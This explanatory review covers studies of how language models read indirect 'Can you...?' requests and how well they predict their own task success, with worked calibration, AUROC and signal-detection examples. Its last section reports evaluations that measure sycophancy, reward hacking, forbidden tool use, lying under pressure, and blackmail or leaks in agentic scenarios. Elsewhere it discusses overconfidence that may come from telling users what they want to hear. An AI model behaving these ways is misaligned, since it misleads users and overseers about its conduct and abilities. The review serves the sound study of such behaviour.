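In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) used a language model to reword requests to email assistants without changing the facts or the intended outcome, then measured what models did with them. The indirect versions used a hint, a stated need, an observation or an expression of uncertainty. In EnronQA, models answered 400 questions from an email archive. In ToolTalk, they used software tools in 50 conversations, and succeeded in a conversation only if they made every required tool call and took no incorrect action.

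| Model | EnronQA, original wording | Change when indirect | ToolTalk, original wording | Change when indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.8% | −3.2 points | 52.7% | −22.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 91.2% | −3.2 points | 37.3% | −19.7 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 90.2% | −1.5 points | 39.3% | −14.3 points |

Performance fell in all six combinations of model and test, and every drop except Kimi's on EnronQA was statistically significant. On a third test, WorkBench, indirect wording lowered GPT-5.6 Terra's success from 90.7% to 80.0%. The agents mostly failed by leaving work undone. On ToolTalk, the share of required tool calls that Terra made fell by 11 points, while its rate of incorrect actions did not change significantly. But rewording itself may account for some of the loss, since shorter versions, which the researchers intended as a neutral comparison, also lowered Terra's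 performance on ToolTalk by nine points.

The study did not test "Can you…?" separately. The closest it came was its formal versions, whose writing instructions suggested openings such as "Could you please confirm…" and "Would you be able to let me know…". Formal wording made no significant difference on EnronQA, but it lowered Terra's success by 14 points on ToolTalk and 12 on WorkBench. On WorkBench, the share of tasks in which the agent made no tool call rose from 0.4% to 12.2%. The agent may have answered "Would you be able to…?" in words instead of acting, or it may have taken a request to "confirm" something as a reason to check with the user first.

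Conventional forms are probably easier for models than hints. *Making Task-Oriented Dialogue Datasets More Natural by Synthetically Generating Indirect User Requests* (Mannekote, Nam and colleagues, 2025) uses "Could you please increase the temperature?" as the plain alternative to the hint "It's cold in here". It reports that large models handle such hints effectively, while the smaller models in virtual assistants often struggle. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that even recent large models are less reliable with hints when they have to carry out a task.

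### Why the request reading may be the default

*A Unified Theory of Language* (2025) proposes that listeners use what they know about the world to tell requests from enquiries. If the action is feasible and would benefit the speaker, the question is probably a request. At a dinner table, "Can you pass the salt?" is therefore probably a request, and "Can you pole-vault?" is probably an enquiry. This test is much less useful when the hearer is a chat model, because the model can attempt nearly any writing task in seconds. A person asked "Can you write a sonnet?" might say that she wrote a few at school, but a user who types the same question to a chat model may well want a sonnet.

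Users also give chat models many instructions indirectly. In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) coded 2,000 English prompts from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations, half from 2023 and half from 2025. They classed 97.7% of the 2023 prompts and 98.4% of the 2025 prompts as directives, a category that includes requests for information as well as action. They give "Can you translate this song?" as an example of an indirect directive. Their scheme has no separate category for users who ask this only to learn whether the model can translate songs, so the percentages do not show how often users mean such questions literally.

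Between 2023 and 2025, prompts became more indirect and fragmentary. The largest change was a shift of 14.9 percentage points from naming the requested action to leaving it implicit. Šekrst and Karlić suggest that users have come to expect the system to work out what they want. If so, a model that always waited for an explicit instruction would suit them less and less.

Instruction tuning could make a model treat "Can you…?" as a request by default. Suppose a training example pairs "Can you write a sonnet about autumn?" with a finished sonnet. Training on it makes a sonnet more likely after that prompt and "Yes, I can" less likely. If 95 out of 100 similar prompts are paired with the finished work and the other five with only a "yes", a model that matches those proportions will produce the work about 95% of the time, unless something else in the prompt distinguishes the cases. Training on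 human preferences could strengthen this tendency, since most raters would presumably prefer a sonnet to a bare "yes".

This kind of training rewards an attempt, whether or not the model is good at the task. If the example responses always comply, a model can learn to start tasks it cannot finish. It would learn to say "no" only if the examples also included suitable refusals or admissions of inability.

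Much of this explanation is inference. Ruis and colleagues' work supports the broader claim that fine-tuning affects how models interpret implicatures, but no experiment appears to show that request-and-response pairs cause models to take ability questions as requests. A researcher could test this by training two copies of a model on the same examples, except that "Can you…?" is followed by the finished work for the first copy and by a literal answer for the second. If the explanation is right, the first copy should comply more often with new questions of this form.

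An older experiment with robots suggests why developers would want models to treat "Can you…?" as a request. In *Thank You for Sharing that Interesting Fact!*, Williams, Thames and colleagues (2018) asked 49 people to give orders to a small wheeled robot controlled by a hidden operator. The robot fetched dishes in a mock restaurant and knocked down towers of cans in another task. It carried out indirect requests for about half the participants but took them literally for the rest, answering "Could you…?" with "Yes, I am able to do that. Please tell me your order." The answer was true, but the robot didn't bring the food.

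The robot could fetch dishes and topple towers equally well in both conditions. The "capability" in the study's title is the ability to understand indirect requests, so the experiment does not show whether doubts about a robot's skill change what people mean by "Could you…?" It does show that people persist in using indirect requests, which made up 52% of the 295 task-related utterances. They averaged 75% of each person's utterances in the restaurant and 16% in the tower task.

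People made fewer indirect requests when the robot replied to them literally. The median share was 40%, compared with 100% when the robot understood them. Williams and colleagues also found that failing to understand these requests harmed the robot's performance and people's opinion of it. A chat model that answered every "Could you…?" with "Yes, I am able to do that" would probably get poor ratings too, and training on those ratings would discourage the literal answer.

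### Learned patterns or recognised intentions

A suitable response to "Can you…?" doesn't settle whether a model has understood an implicature. One view is that learned patterns of use are enough for understanding. *A Unified Theory of Language* also holds that English has two "Can you X?" constructions, and adds that people can learn such constructions from a few examples. The theory is about people, but someone who holds this view could extend it to a model that has learned the same two uses and when each applies. The experiments in which people understood conventional requests without a long chain of inference also support this view, because if habit is enough for a person, it seems unfair to demand more of a model.

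The opposing view starts from Grice, for whom a speaker who means something intends the hearer to recognise that intention. Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, hold that a listener needs *theory of mind*, the ability to reason about other people's beliefs and intentions, to interpret an indirect request. They built simulated scenarios in which the same question calls for different responses depending on what the characters know. For example, one character asks another "Can you open the window?" when the handle is broken:

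- If only the listener knows about the handle, the question is a request, and the listener should explain that the window won't open.
- If only the speaker knows, the listener will still take it as a request and should try to open the window.
- If both know, and each knows that the other knows, the speaker is asking whether the window can be opened despite the broken handle.

The same distinction applies to a chat model that has no tool for making images. A user who doesn't know this and asks "Can you draw a cat?" probably wants a picture. A user who has just read about the missing tool may be asking whether the model can draw one with keyboard characters. The second user would learn nothing from a reply that only mentions the missing tool.

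Lombardi and Lenci ran 200 simulations, which also included other indirect speech acts and irony, and had GPT-4o-mini choose the listener's next action from four options. The model often chose actions that did not fit the characters' beliefs. They conclude that earlier successes on theory-of-mind tests may have come from shallow statistical associations. That is possible, but one small model's failures are weak evidence about larger models. A wrong choice also does not prove that a listener cannot recognise intentions, since people misread each other too.

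Experiments could settle some of the disagreement. If a model's responses changed appropriately with the speaker's beliefs across many unfamiliar scenarios, familiar phrases would be a less plausible explanation for its success. DRInQ already counts against the simplest version of that explanation, because the best models did far better than chance when the same wording had different meanings. But a philosopher who thinks that recognising an intention requires a mind with beliefs of its own could reject any test score as proof, while one who thinks that understanding consists in using language appropriately would need no further evidence if the model did so.

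The same problem arises in interpreting a model's "I can't." A person who says "Sorry, I can't" to avoid lending money intends the hearer to believe that she is unable to. If a model has no such intentions, its "I can't" is not an excuse in the same sense. "Evasive" or "polite" may still describe how the reply sounds, but using these words does not show that the model had a purpose in giving it.

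On either view, a model that answers "Can you write a sonnet?" with a competent sonnet gives evidence that it can write one, even if the user only wanted to know whether it could. Both views are also compatible with a change of context changing the model's reply but not its capability. And users can infer more from a model's "yes" than the word literally means, and be misled, whether or not the model intended the implication.

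## How closely predictions of success match performance

Researchers check a model's answers by asking whether it can do each of many tasks, having it attempt each task separately, and comparing the answers with the results. Most ask for an *in-advance estimate*, the model's stated chance of success before it attempts the task, because a percentage gives more information than a yes or no.

### Overconfidence and discrimination

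*Overconfidence* measures how far the estimates are too high on average:

overconfidence = mean stated chance of success − actual success rate

A model that gives an average estimate of 75% and solves 60% of the tasks is overconfident by 15 percentage points. If the average estimate minus the success rate is negative, the model is underconfident. Zero overconfidence is necessary for good *calibration*, the match between stated chances and actual success rates, but it does not make the estimates useful. A model that solves 60% of the tasks and gives an estimate of 60% for every one has no overconfidence, but its estimates do not help in choosing which tasks to assign to it.

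*Discrimination* is how well the answers separate the tasks a model can do from those it cannot. The usual measure for percentages is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It has a simple meaning. Take one task that the model solved and one that it failed, both at random. The AUROC is the chance that the solved task had the higher estimate, with ties counting as half:

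AUROC = P(solved task has the higher estimate) + ½ P(the estimates are equal)

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation of solved from failed tasks gives 1. Suppose a model estimates its chance of success at 90%, 80% and 60% on three tasks that it solves, and at 85% and 60% on two that it fails. There are six ways to pair a solved task with a failed one. The solved task has the higher estimate in three pairs and ties in one, which counts as half, so the AUROC is 3.5/6, or about 0.58. The mean estimate is 75% and the success rate is 60%, so the model is overconfident by 15 percentage points on average.

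Subtracting 15 points from all five estimates would remove the overconfidence, but the AUROC would still be 0.58. As *Last Step Matters* (2026) points out, any correction that keeps the estimates in the same order leaves AUROC unchanged. A developer with enough past results can therefore correct overconfidence with arithmetic, but needs new information about the tasks or the model to improve poor discrimination.

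### Sensitivity and bias in yes or no answers

For yes or no answers, psychologists use *signal detection theory*, which separates what a person can tell apart from how readily the person says yes. Let *H* be the rate at which a model says yes to tasks it can solve, and *F* the rate at which it says yes to tasks it cannot. The two measures are:

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −[z(*H*) + z(*F*)] / 2

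The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, and z(0.95) is about 1.64, because 95% of a normal distribution lies below a point 1.64 standard deviations above its mean.

The formulas assume that each task produces a signal of how doable it is, and that the model says yes when the signal passes a cutoff. They also assume that the signals for solvable and unsolvable tasks form two bell curves of equal width. *Sensitivity*, *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the curves, and it is zero when the answers do not separate solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. The *criterion*, *c*, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the curves. It measures *response bias*, a tendency to say yes or no regardless of the task. A negative *c* means a tendency to say yes.

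In a hypothetical example, a model attempts 100 tasks and solves 60. An evaluator asks the model about each task in two different wordings.

| | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to the 60 solvable tasks | 57 (*H* = 0.95) | 45 (*H* = 0.75) |
| Yes to the 40 unsolvable tasks | 33 (*F* = 0.825) | 19 (*F* = 0.475) |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Criterion, *c* | −1.29 | −0.31 |
| Share of yes answers minus success rate | +30 points | +4 points |
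| Correct answers | 64 | 66 |

The model says yes to 90 tasks under wording A and looks very overconfident, but it says yes to only 64 under wording B and looks almost perfectly calibrated. Overclaims fall from 33 to 19, while underclaims rise from 3 to 15. *d′* differs by only 0.03, which is far smaller than chance variation with so few tasks. The model is less ready to say yes under wording B, but its answers distinguish the tasks it can do from those it can't about equally well under both wordings.

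The share of correct answers would not have revealed this, because a model that said yes to everything would still get 60 right, only a few fewer than under either wording. The method also can't score such a model directly, because z is infinite when *H* or *F* is exactly 1. Researchers then have to adjust the rates slightly or collect more answers, and a model that almost never says no gives them few "no" answers to estimate from.

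### Estimates for 1,140 programming tasks

In the best-known study of advance estimates, Barkan and colleagues asked models to give their chance of success as a percentage. The first of their three experiments used the 1,140 Python problems in the BigCodeBench benchmark. They told each model not to solve the problem yet, and asked how likely it was to solve it correctly in a single attempt. They also warned that it might have to solve the problem later and that failure would be a very costly mistake. The model then attempted each problem in response to a separate prompt.

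Every Llama, GPT and Claude model tested overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail (AUROC above 0.5). In the Llama and GPT families, neither overconfidence nor discrimination showed a trend with general ability. In the Claude family, each more capable model was less overconfident and discrimination seemed to improve, but most Claude models still discriminated worse than several Llama and GPT models.

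### Nine contracts in a row

The second experiment tested whether models learn from their results. The one-dollar contracts came in sequences of nine, and the model could see its earlier decisions, programs and profits before each new offer. To build the sequences, the researchers found 271 problems that all their models solved and 193 that all of them failed. They replaced some problems for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. They ran one trial for each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable problems, so half of the offers at each position were solvable. Leaving out the problems on which the models differed probably made good and bad offers easier to tell apart.

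The notation for yes or no answers also works for these decisions, with *H* and *F* as the rates at which a model accepts solvable and unsolvable contracts. Half the offers earn a dollar when the model accepts them and half lose one, so:

expected profit per contract = (*H* − *F*) / 2

In the invented example, a model would earn about 6 cents per contract with the rates from wording A and about 14 cents with those from wording B. It could more than double its profit by becoming choosier, without getting any better at telling the contracts apart.

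Claude 3.5 Sonnet seems to have done much the same. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, the share a perfect judge would accept, and its profits rose, but its AUROC did not improve. GPT-4.1 hardly changed how many contracts it accepted, and its profit stayed at about zero. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract, again mainly because they accepted fewer. No model fully corrected its estimates. Even with a record of earlier failures, all the models still gave average estimates above 50%.

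The result is hard to interpret because the instructions described accepting a contract and failing as a sign of overconfidence, and told the models to be "more judicious in the future". A model that then began declining more offers may have learnt something about its chances of success, or it may have been following the instruction.

To test whether the decisions fitted the stated percentages, the researchers grouped the offers by how much money the model had made so far, then looked for a cutoff percentage in each group that separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These cutoffs predicted nearly all the decisions. A model that maximised only average profit would accept any contract with a stated chance of success above 50%, but the cutoffs were generally higher. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion, like that of people who turn down a slightly favourable bet.

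The same pattern would appear if the model inflated its stated percentages and partly corrected for this in its decisions. It might write "60%" but decline because its actual chance of success made the offer a poor one. The reply format also favours agreement between percentage and decision, since the model had to write one after the other on the same line and could have based its decision on the number it had just written. Asking for the two in separate conversations would be a stricter test.

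In both experiments, the researchers asked for probabilities or for business decisions with a stated penalty, rather than a yes or no to "Can you do this?" in an ordinary conversation. A model may answer more carefully when a prompt describes the penalty for failure than when a user asks casually, so the results don't necessarily apply to conversational answers.

### Why the researchers switched off hidden reasoning

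Barkan and colleagues allowed no hidden reasoning in the first two experiments, so that no model could solve a problem before estimating its chances of success. Otherwise, a model might have judged a finished solution, which is a different and often easier task.

Switching off hidden reasoning solved one problem, but it may also have made it harder for models to judge a task's difficulty without solving it. People often use these models with reasoning switched on, so the experiments measured both estimates and performance in a less usual setting. The contract prompts stated that the model would have to answer without any working, but the prompts in the first experiment mentioned only "a single attempt". A model might therefore have based its estimate on how well it does when it can reason first, which would make the estimate too high for the test conditions. That cannot explain the overconfidence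 of the older models, which had no hidden reasoning to switch off.

A better solution is to choose tasks that are too long to complete in hidden reasoning. In their third experiment, the researchers used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which involve fixing problems in existing code. The model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as opening files or running commands, and it estimated its chance of success after each one. The first estimate therefore came just after the model had started work, but before it could have finished. In the instructions, the researchers stressed that they were evaluating the accuracy of the model's estimates, not its success.

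For most of the ten models, estimates did not improve as the models learnt more about each task, contrary to what Barkan and colleagues had expected. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly raised their estimates on tasks they would go on to solve, which at first improved their discrimination. Later they also slowly raised their estimates on tasks they would fail, and the improvement disappeared. The four models that used hidden reasoning did no better than the others on overconfidence or discrimination.

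### Results from 2026

Newer models are still overconfident on long tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems. Before any attempt, the model estimated the chance that an agent built on the same model would succeed. It could read the code but not change or run it.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested one large model, GLM-5.2, and two small ones on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer terminal. Each model estimated its chance of success after reading only the task description. It then attempted every task 32 times, which measures its true chance of success much better than a single attempt would.

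| Model | Tasks | Success rate | Overconfidence before the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | SWE-bench Pro | 35% | 35 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | SWE-bench Pro | 22% | 77 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 27% | 37 points |
| GLM-5.2 | OpenThoughts-TBLite | 73% | 13 points |
| Tmax-9B | OpenThoughts-TBLite | 55% | 22 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | OpenThoughts-TBLite | 42% | 38 points |
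| GLM-5.2 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 22% | 41 points |

Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 99%, so it hardly distinguished between tasks, and its AUROC was 0.53. The other two models in that study did somewhat better, with 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5. These values are uncertain because there were only 100 tasks. The 95% confidence intervals were 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude Opus 4.5.

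The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated chance of success and the outcome, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower scores are better. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.33. Predicting its overall success rate of 35% for every task would have scored 0.35 × 0.65, or about 0.23. For Claude Opus 4.5, the corresponding figures are 0.34 and 0.20. A user who knew either model's overall success rate from past results would therefore have made better forecasts by using that rate for every task than by taking the model's estimates at face value.

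Suvarna and colleagues give two examples that show where such estimates fail and where they succeed. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 each predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On another task, GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times, while Qwen3.5-9B predicted 18% and succeeded once. The researchers selected these examples as illustrations, so the examples do not show how often a small model predicts its failures accurately.

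Kaddour and colleagues also asked each model to judge a completed patch (a proposed change to the code) after an attempt. The models were still heavily overconfident. Their AUROCs were slightly lower than before the attempt, though the differences were not statistically significant. One possible reason is that a plausible patch raises a model's confidence even when the patch is wrong.

The models lowered their estimates when told to look for bugs in the patches. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 11 points for correct patches and 12 for incorrect ones, so it became more cautious but no better at telling correct patches from incorrect ones. Gemini 3 Pro lowered its estimates by 5 points for correct patches and 18 for incorrect ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 by 8 and 16. This suggests that these two models did get better at telling them apart, but neither difference was statistically significant.

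*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separates two abilities that can produce a respectable AUROC. A model may recognise that one task is easier than another, or it may notice that one attempt at a task is going better than another attempt at the same task. The usual pooled AUROC mixes the two. Before the first step there is no attempt to observe, so a model can do well only by ranking the tasks. It could do this by recognising which tasks are hard for AI systems in general, without knowing anything about itself.

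### When a model disagrees with itself

Two studies by Kale and Nadadur tested whether a model's judgements of its abilities are consistent, which avoided the need to check solutions. In *Line of Duty* (2025), the researchers asked five models to write tasks they could do and tasks they could not. The researchers then gave each model 400 tasks of each kind and told it either to complete each task or to reject it and give a reason. For tasks the model had called infeasible, they counted agreement only when it rejected the task for the same reason.

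The highest agreement between predictions and performance was 80%, which GPT-4o and Mistral Large each reached under one of two sets of prompts. The paper's results contradict its abstract, which says that such models are unsure of their abilities more than 80% of the time.

The study calls a model overconfident when it rejects a task that it had called feasible, and conservative when it attempts one that it had called infeasible. It combines the two rates into a score:

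confidence balance = (overconfidence rate − conservatism rate) / the larger of the two rates

The average score was 0.90 for tasks near the limits of a model's skill or computing power, −0.35 for tasks with missing or incoherent context, and −0.38 for ambiguous tasks. The models therefore tended to overstate their ability to do difficult tasks, and to attempt vague requests after saying they could not handle them.

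The score measures only which kind of inconsistency is more common, not how common either is. GPT-4o scored 1, the maximum, on tasks near the limits of its skill, even though its judgements of those tasks agreed 88% of the time. The average score for ethically sensitive tasks was also positive, at 0.61. Kale and Nadadur attribute this to ethical rules being stricter when a model has to answer than when it only writes tasks. If they are right, the model's later rejection is a refusal, and "overconfidence" is a poor name for the disagreement.

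In the later *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) tested whether small changes to a task would alter a model's judgement of its feasibility. Four models each wrote problems in science, technology, engineering and medicine that they considered feasible, and confirmed this in a second check. The researchers made three altered versions of each problem, 408 per model. They had another model replace technical terms with equivalents, translated the instructions into German, French or Spanish, changed the numbers by about 15% and reordered lists. The model that wrote the problem could answer each new version or declare it infeasible.

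Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected 46% of the altered tasks, Mistral Large 58%, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 79% each. Kale and Nadadur conclude that the models based their confidence on memorised problems rather than on an understanding of the principles behind them.

Some of these rejections could be the usual disagreement between one answer and the next. The figures in *Line of Duty* imply that, under one set of prompts, GPT-4o rejected about 13% of the tasks it had called feasible, and about 21% under the other, even though the tasks had not changed. Both rates are far below 79%, so the alterations probably did matter, but the two studies used different tasks and instructions. Giving the models their original problems again, under the same instructions as the altered ones, would provide a better baseline.

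It is also unclear whether the rejections were mistakes. Changing every number by 15% can make a sound problem impossible, such as when a list of probabilities no longer adds up to 1, and the researchers checked only a tenth of the altered tasks by hand. Both studies show that judgements of feasibility are unstable, which is a reason not to trust any single answer. But because neither study measured whether the models solved the tasks correctly, they do not show whether the first or second judgement was closer to the model's actual capability.

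### How people compare

People are often overconfident too. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, gave people and chatbots the same tasks in five studies. In three of them, both groups did a short practice round, then predicted how many answers they would get right in the main round. These three studies had one task each: guessing what 20 quick sketches showed, answering 22 trivia questions about popular culture, and answering 30 questions about life at an unnamed university. The table gives the average number of correct answers that each group predicted, followed by the number it achieved. The chatbot versions varied between studies.

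| | Sketches (of 20) | Trivia (of 22) | University life (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.1 / 12.4 | 11.2 / 11.5 | 18.0 / 15.5 |
| ChatGPT | 13.2 / 12.5 | 17.1 / 13.8 | 22.7 / 16.3 |
| Gemini | 10.0 / 0.9 | 14.8 / 9.8 | 17.8 / 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet | not tested | 14.1 / 16.2 | 18.9 / 19.3 |
| Claude Haiku | not tested | 14.8 / 13.2 | 18.0 / 14.1 |

Overconfidence is common but not universal, since Claude Sonnet underestimated its own performance in both studies that included it. In the trivia study, people's average prediction was almost exactly right because guesses that were far too high and far too low cancelled out. The typical person missed by 3.5 questions, compared with about 2.2 for Sonnet.

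After the main round, participants estimated how many answers they had got right. Gemini had identified fewer than one sketch on average, yet it raised its estimate from 10 to 14.4. ChatGPT raised its estimate for the sketches from 13.2 to 16.1, while people lowered theirs slightly and became more accurate. In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Cash told Bittel that the models "tended, if anything, to get more overconfident". This fairly describes the sketch results but not the trivia study, where both Claude models' estimates became more accurate after the task.

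The study also measured discrimination, using the confidence that participants gave after each answer. For the sketches, people had an AUROC of 0.79, ChatGPT 0.76 and Gemini 0.74. Gemini's confidence therefore distinguished its few correct guesses from its wrong ones fairly well, even though it greatly misjudged how many were correct. Its AUROC is imprecise because it had so few correct guesses. For the trivia, people were at chance with 0.50 and Sonnet did best with 0.65. These figures are not directly comparable with those for estimates made in advance, because the models had already answered.

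### What overconfidence proves

The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* describes two possible reasons why models sound too certain. They may fail to recognise that an answer is wrong, or they may "know" that it is doubtful but give it confidently anyway because training has pushed them towards pleasing users. The same explanations apply to predictions of success. A model could predict a 90% success rate on tasks it solves half the time either because it has poor knowledge of its abilities or because it tells users what they want to hear.

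Some of the evidence points to poor self-knowledge rather than compliance. Barkan and colleagues warned models about costly mistakes and, in the third experiment, told them that accurate estimates were the goal. A model trying to suit the user should then have given cautious estimates, but all the models remained overconfident. The warnings may still have had some effect, but the researchers did not report results without them for comparison.

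Models' stated confidence also depends partly on the conversation. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* reports that asking models to answer as an expert, a layperson or a member of a particular social group changed their stated confidence in stereotyped ways. Their accuracy stayed the same, so the change in confidence cannot reflect a change in ability. This does not show that ordinary overconfidence comes from compliance, because playing a role is not the same as pleasing a user.

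Overconfidence can also arise without either cause. If a model's estimates change little with difficulty, they will be too high on hard tests and may be too low on easy ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted a score of 64% on the trivia and got 73%. Claude Opus 4.5's predictions for SWE-bench Pro also averaged 64%, but it solved only 27% of the tasks. The models and tasks differ, but these results show how much the finding can depend on the test. Researchers who want to challenge the latest models tend to choose hard tests, which makes them more likely to find overconfidence.

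The models that Suvarna and colleagues tested lowered their estimates on the harder benchmark by almost as much as their success rates fell. Qwen3.5-9B's estimate fell from about 80% to about 63%, while its success rate fell from 42% to 22%. It adjusted for the difference in difficulty, but its estimates were about 40 points too high on both benchmarks. Either a general readiness to say yes or a mistaken belief about its overall skill would produce this pattern.

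Discrimination is harder to explain by compliance alone. Compliance could raise every estimate, but it would not by itself produce higher estimates for the tasks that a model can solve. An AUROC reliably above 0.5 therefore shows that the answers contain some information about the tasks. A low AUROC is weaker evidence that the model lacks such information, because a model that answers "99%" for nearly every task may have information that its answers do not reflect.

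Evaluators could learn more by changing what the user seems to want while keeping the tasks and the conditions of the attempt the same. If the estimates or the number of yes answers changed, the conversation would have to be the cause, since the model's capability had not changed. In the invented example, the change of wording removed 26 of the 30 points by which yes answers exceeded successes. The other four could have come from either compliance or a mistaken belief about ability.

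## Whether the answer is about the model itself

Most of the models Barkan and colleagues tested predicted their successes better than chance, but they may have done so by recognising which tasks are hard for AI systems in general. For example, a model with no calculator could correctly say "no" to long multiplication and "yes" to naming capital cities, but the same answers would be right for almost any other chat model.

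A model that answers from general knowledge of what AI systems can usually do will be wrong when its own abilities are unusual, for example if its developer has trained it to multiply well. Users have the most to gain from asking such a model about its abilities, because they cannot guess the answer from other models.

### Taking the model out of the prediction

Researchers test whether an answer is about the model by comparing it with predictions that do not depend on that model's self-knowledge. They have three main controls:

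- A *generic-subject question* asks about capable AI systems in general instead of "you". If its answers predict the model's results equally well, the word "you" has added nothing.
- Other models can answer the same question about themselves. If their answers predict this model's results as well as its own answers do, its answers are not specific to it.
- Other models' measured results need no question at all. Their average success rate on each task shows how far the model's results follow from what is hard for everyone.

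If a model is only as accurate as these controls, its accuracy is not evidence that it has information about itself. It may still have such information, since two predictions can be equally accurate for different reasons.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, used all three controls on twelve model entries. Six were small or mid-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested once with reasoning off and once with a little reasoning. Most of the nine evaluations were about conduct rather than ability. Each evaluation has a set of conditions, such as academic subjects, and a measured rate for each, such as the share of questions the model answers correctly.

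The models predicted these rates when asked questions such as "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you…?" The main score is the correlation, *r*, between predicted and measured rates. It is 1 when the two have a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 when they have no linear relationship. A model that predicts the same rate for every condition also scores 0. Because *r* does not depend on the overall level of the predictions, a model can be very overconfident and still score well.

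The table's first column of figures is for models that saw only a description of the situation. The next two are for models that saw the exact test items. The last column uses the average measured rates of the other models.

| Evaluation | What the rate measures | "You", description only | "You", items shown | AI in general, items shown | Other models' results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Multiple-choice questions answered correctly | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.40 | +0.83 |
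| Sycophancy | Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | +0.03 | +0.37 | +0.43 | +0.67 |
| Reward hacking | Wrong answers chosen because they earn more points | +0.02 | +0.29 | +0.38 | +0.89 |
| DiscrimEval | Gaps in favourable decisions between demographic groups | −0.11 | +0.26 | +0.26 | +0.31 |
| PropensityBench | Use of a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.00 | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.46 |
| τ² policy | Forbidden changes to airline bookings | +0.01 | +0.11 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
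| τ² transfer | Customers passed to a human agent | +0.08 | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.38 |
| MASK | Lies told under pressure | +0.08 | +0.20 | +0.37 | +0.73 |
| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leaks or letting someone die | +0.19 | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.30 |
| **Overall** | | **+0.04** | **+0.24** | **+0.28** | **+0.53** |

Models' self-reports from a description barely predicted their behaviour. Showing the models the exact items helped, but asking about a generic subject instead of "you" worked just as well. The average difference between the two questions was −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to +0.03), so any advantage from asking about "you" is probably very small. Other models' answers about themselves were better predictors still, at +0.35. When the researchers compared each model's answers with every model's behaviour, the answers correlated at +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and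 at +0.25 with that of the others.

Giving a model its own measured results on other conditions raised the correlation to +0.19, but Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same record, reached +0.28. Sonnet may have been better at reading such records, so the researchers also had six models read one another's records. The models predicted about equally well from their own record (+0.24) and from another model's (+0.25). The useful information was in the record, and models had no special advantage in using their own.

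### What the capability evaluation can show

Of the nine evaluations, the capability evaluation is the closest to an ability question. It measured each model's accuracy on 20 multiple-choice questions in each of 57 subjects, and the reported correlations cover the 23 subjects reserved for the final test. When models were asked how well they would do in each subject, their answers had a correlation of +0.06 with their measured accuracy. When they were asked about AI in general, the correlation was +0.10. When they could see the questions, the correlations were +0.43 and +0.40. The measured accuracy of other models reached +0.83, so a user who wants to know which subjects a model is good at would learn much more from other models' results than from asking it.

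This evaluation is a poor test of self-knowledge, though, because the models largely found the same subjects hard. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much there was for self-knowledge to explain:

model-specific share = 1 − (*r*<sub>pool</sub> / *c*)²

Here *r*<sub>pool</sub> is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average. The ceiling, *c*, is the correlation a perfect predictor would reach. It is below 1 because a rate based on 20 questions depends partly on luck. For capability the share was about 4%, so *r*<sub>pool</sub> was about 98% of the ceiling, and even a model with perfect self-knowledge could hardly have predicted its rates better than the other models' average did.

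Averaging over a subject may also hide some self-knowledge. Two models can each answer 12 of 20 chemistry questions correctly without getting the same 12 right. A model that could predict which questions it would answer correctly would get no credit for this if its chemistry average was the same as other models'.

The share was much larger for τ² policy and DiscrimEval, at about 97% and 76%. Self-prediction was still weak on both, but τ² policy had only seven test conditions, and the models were given only the start of each long interaction. Across all nine evaluations, self-predictions made with the items in view added a little to what other models' results could predict (additional correlation +0.12, 95% confidence interval +0.05 to +0.20), mostly because of DiscrimEval and sycophancy. This may reflect some self-knowledge, or the models may have used information in the items that the other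 models' average did not capture.

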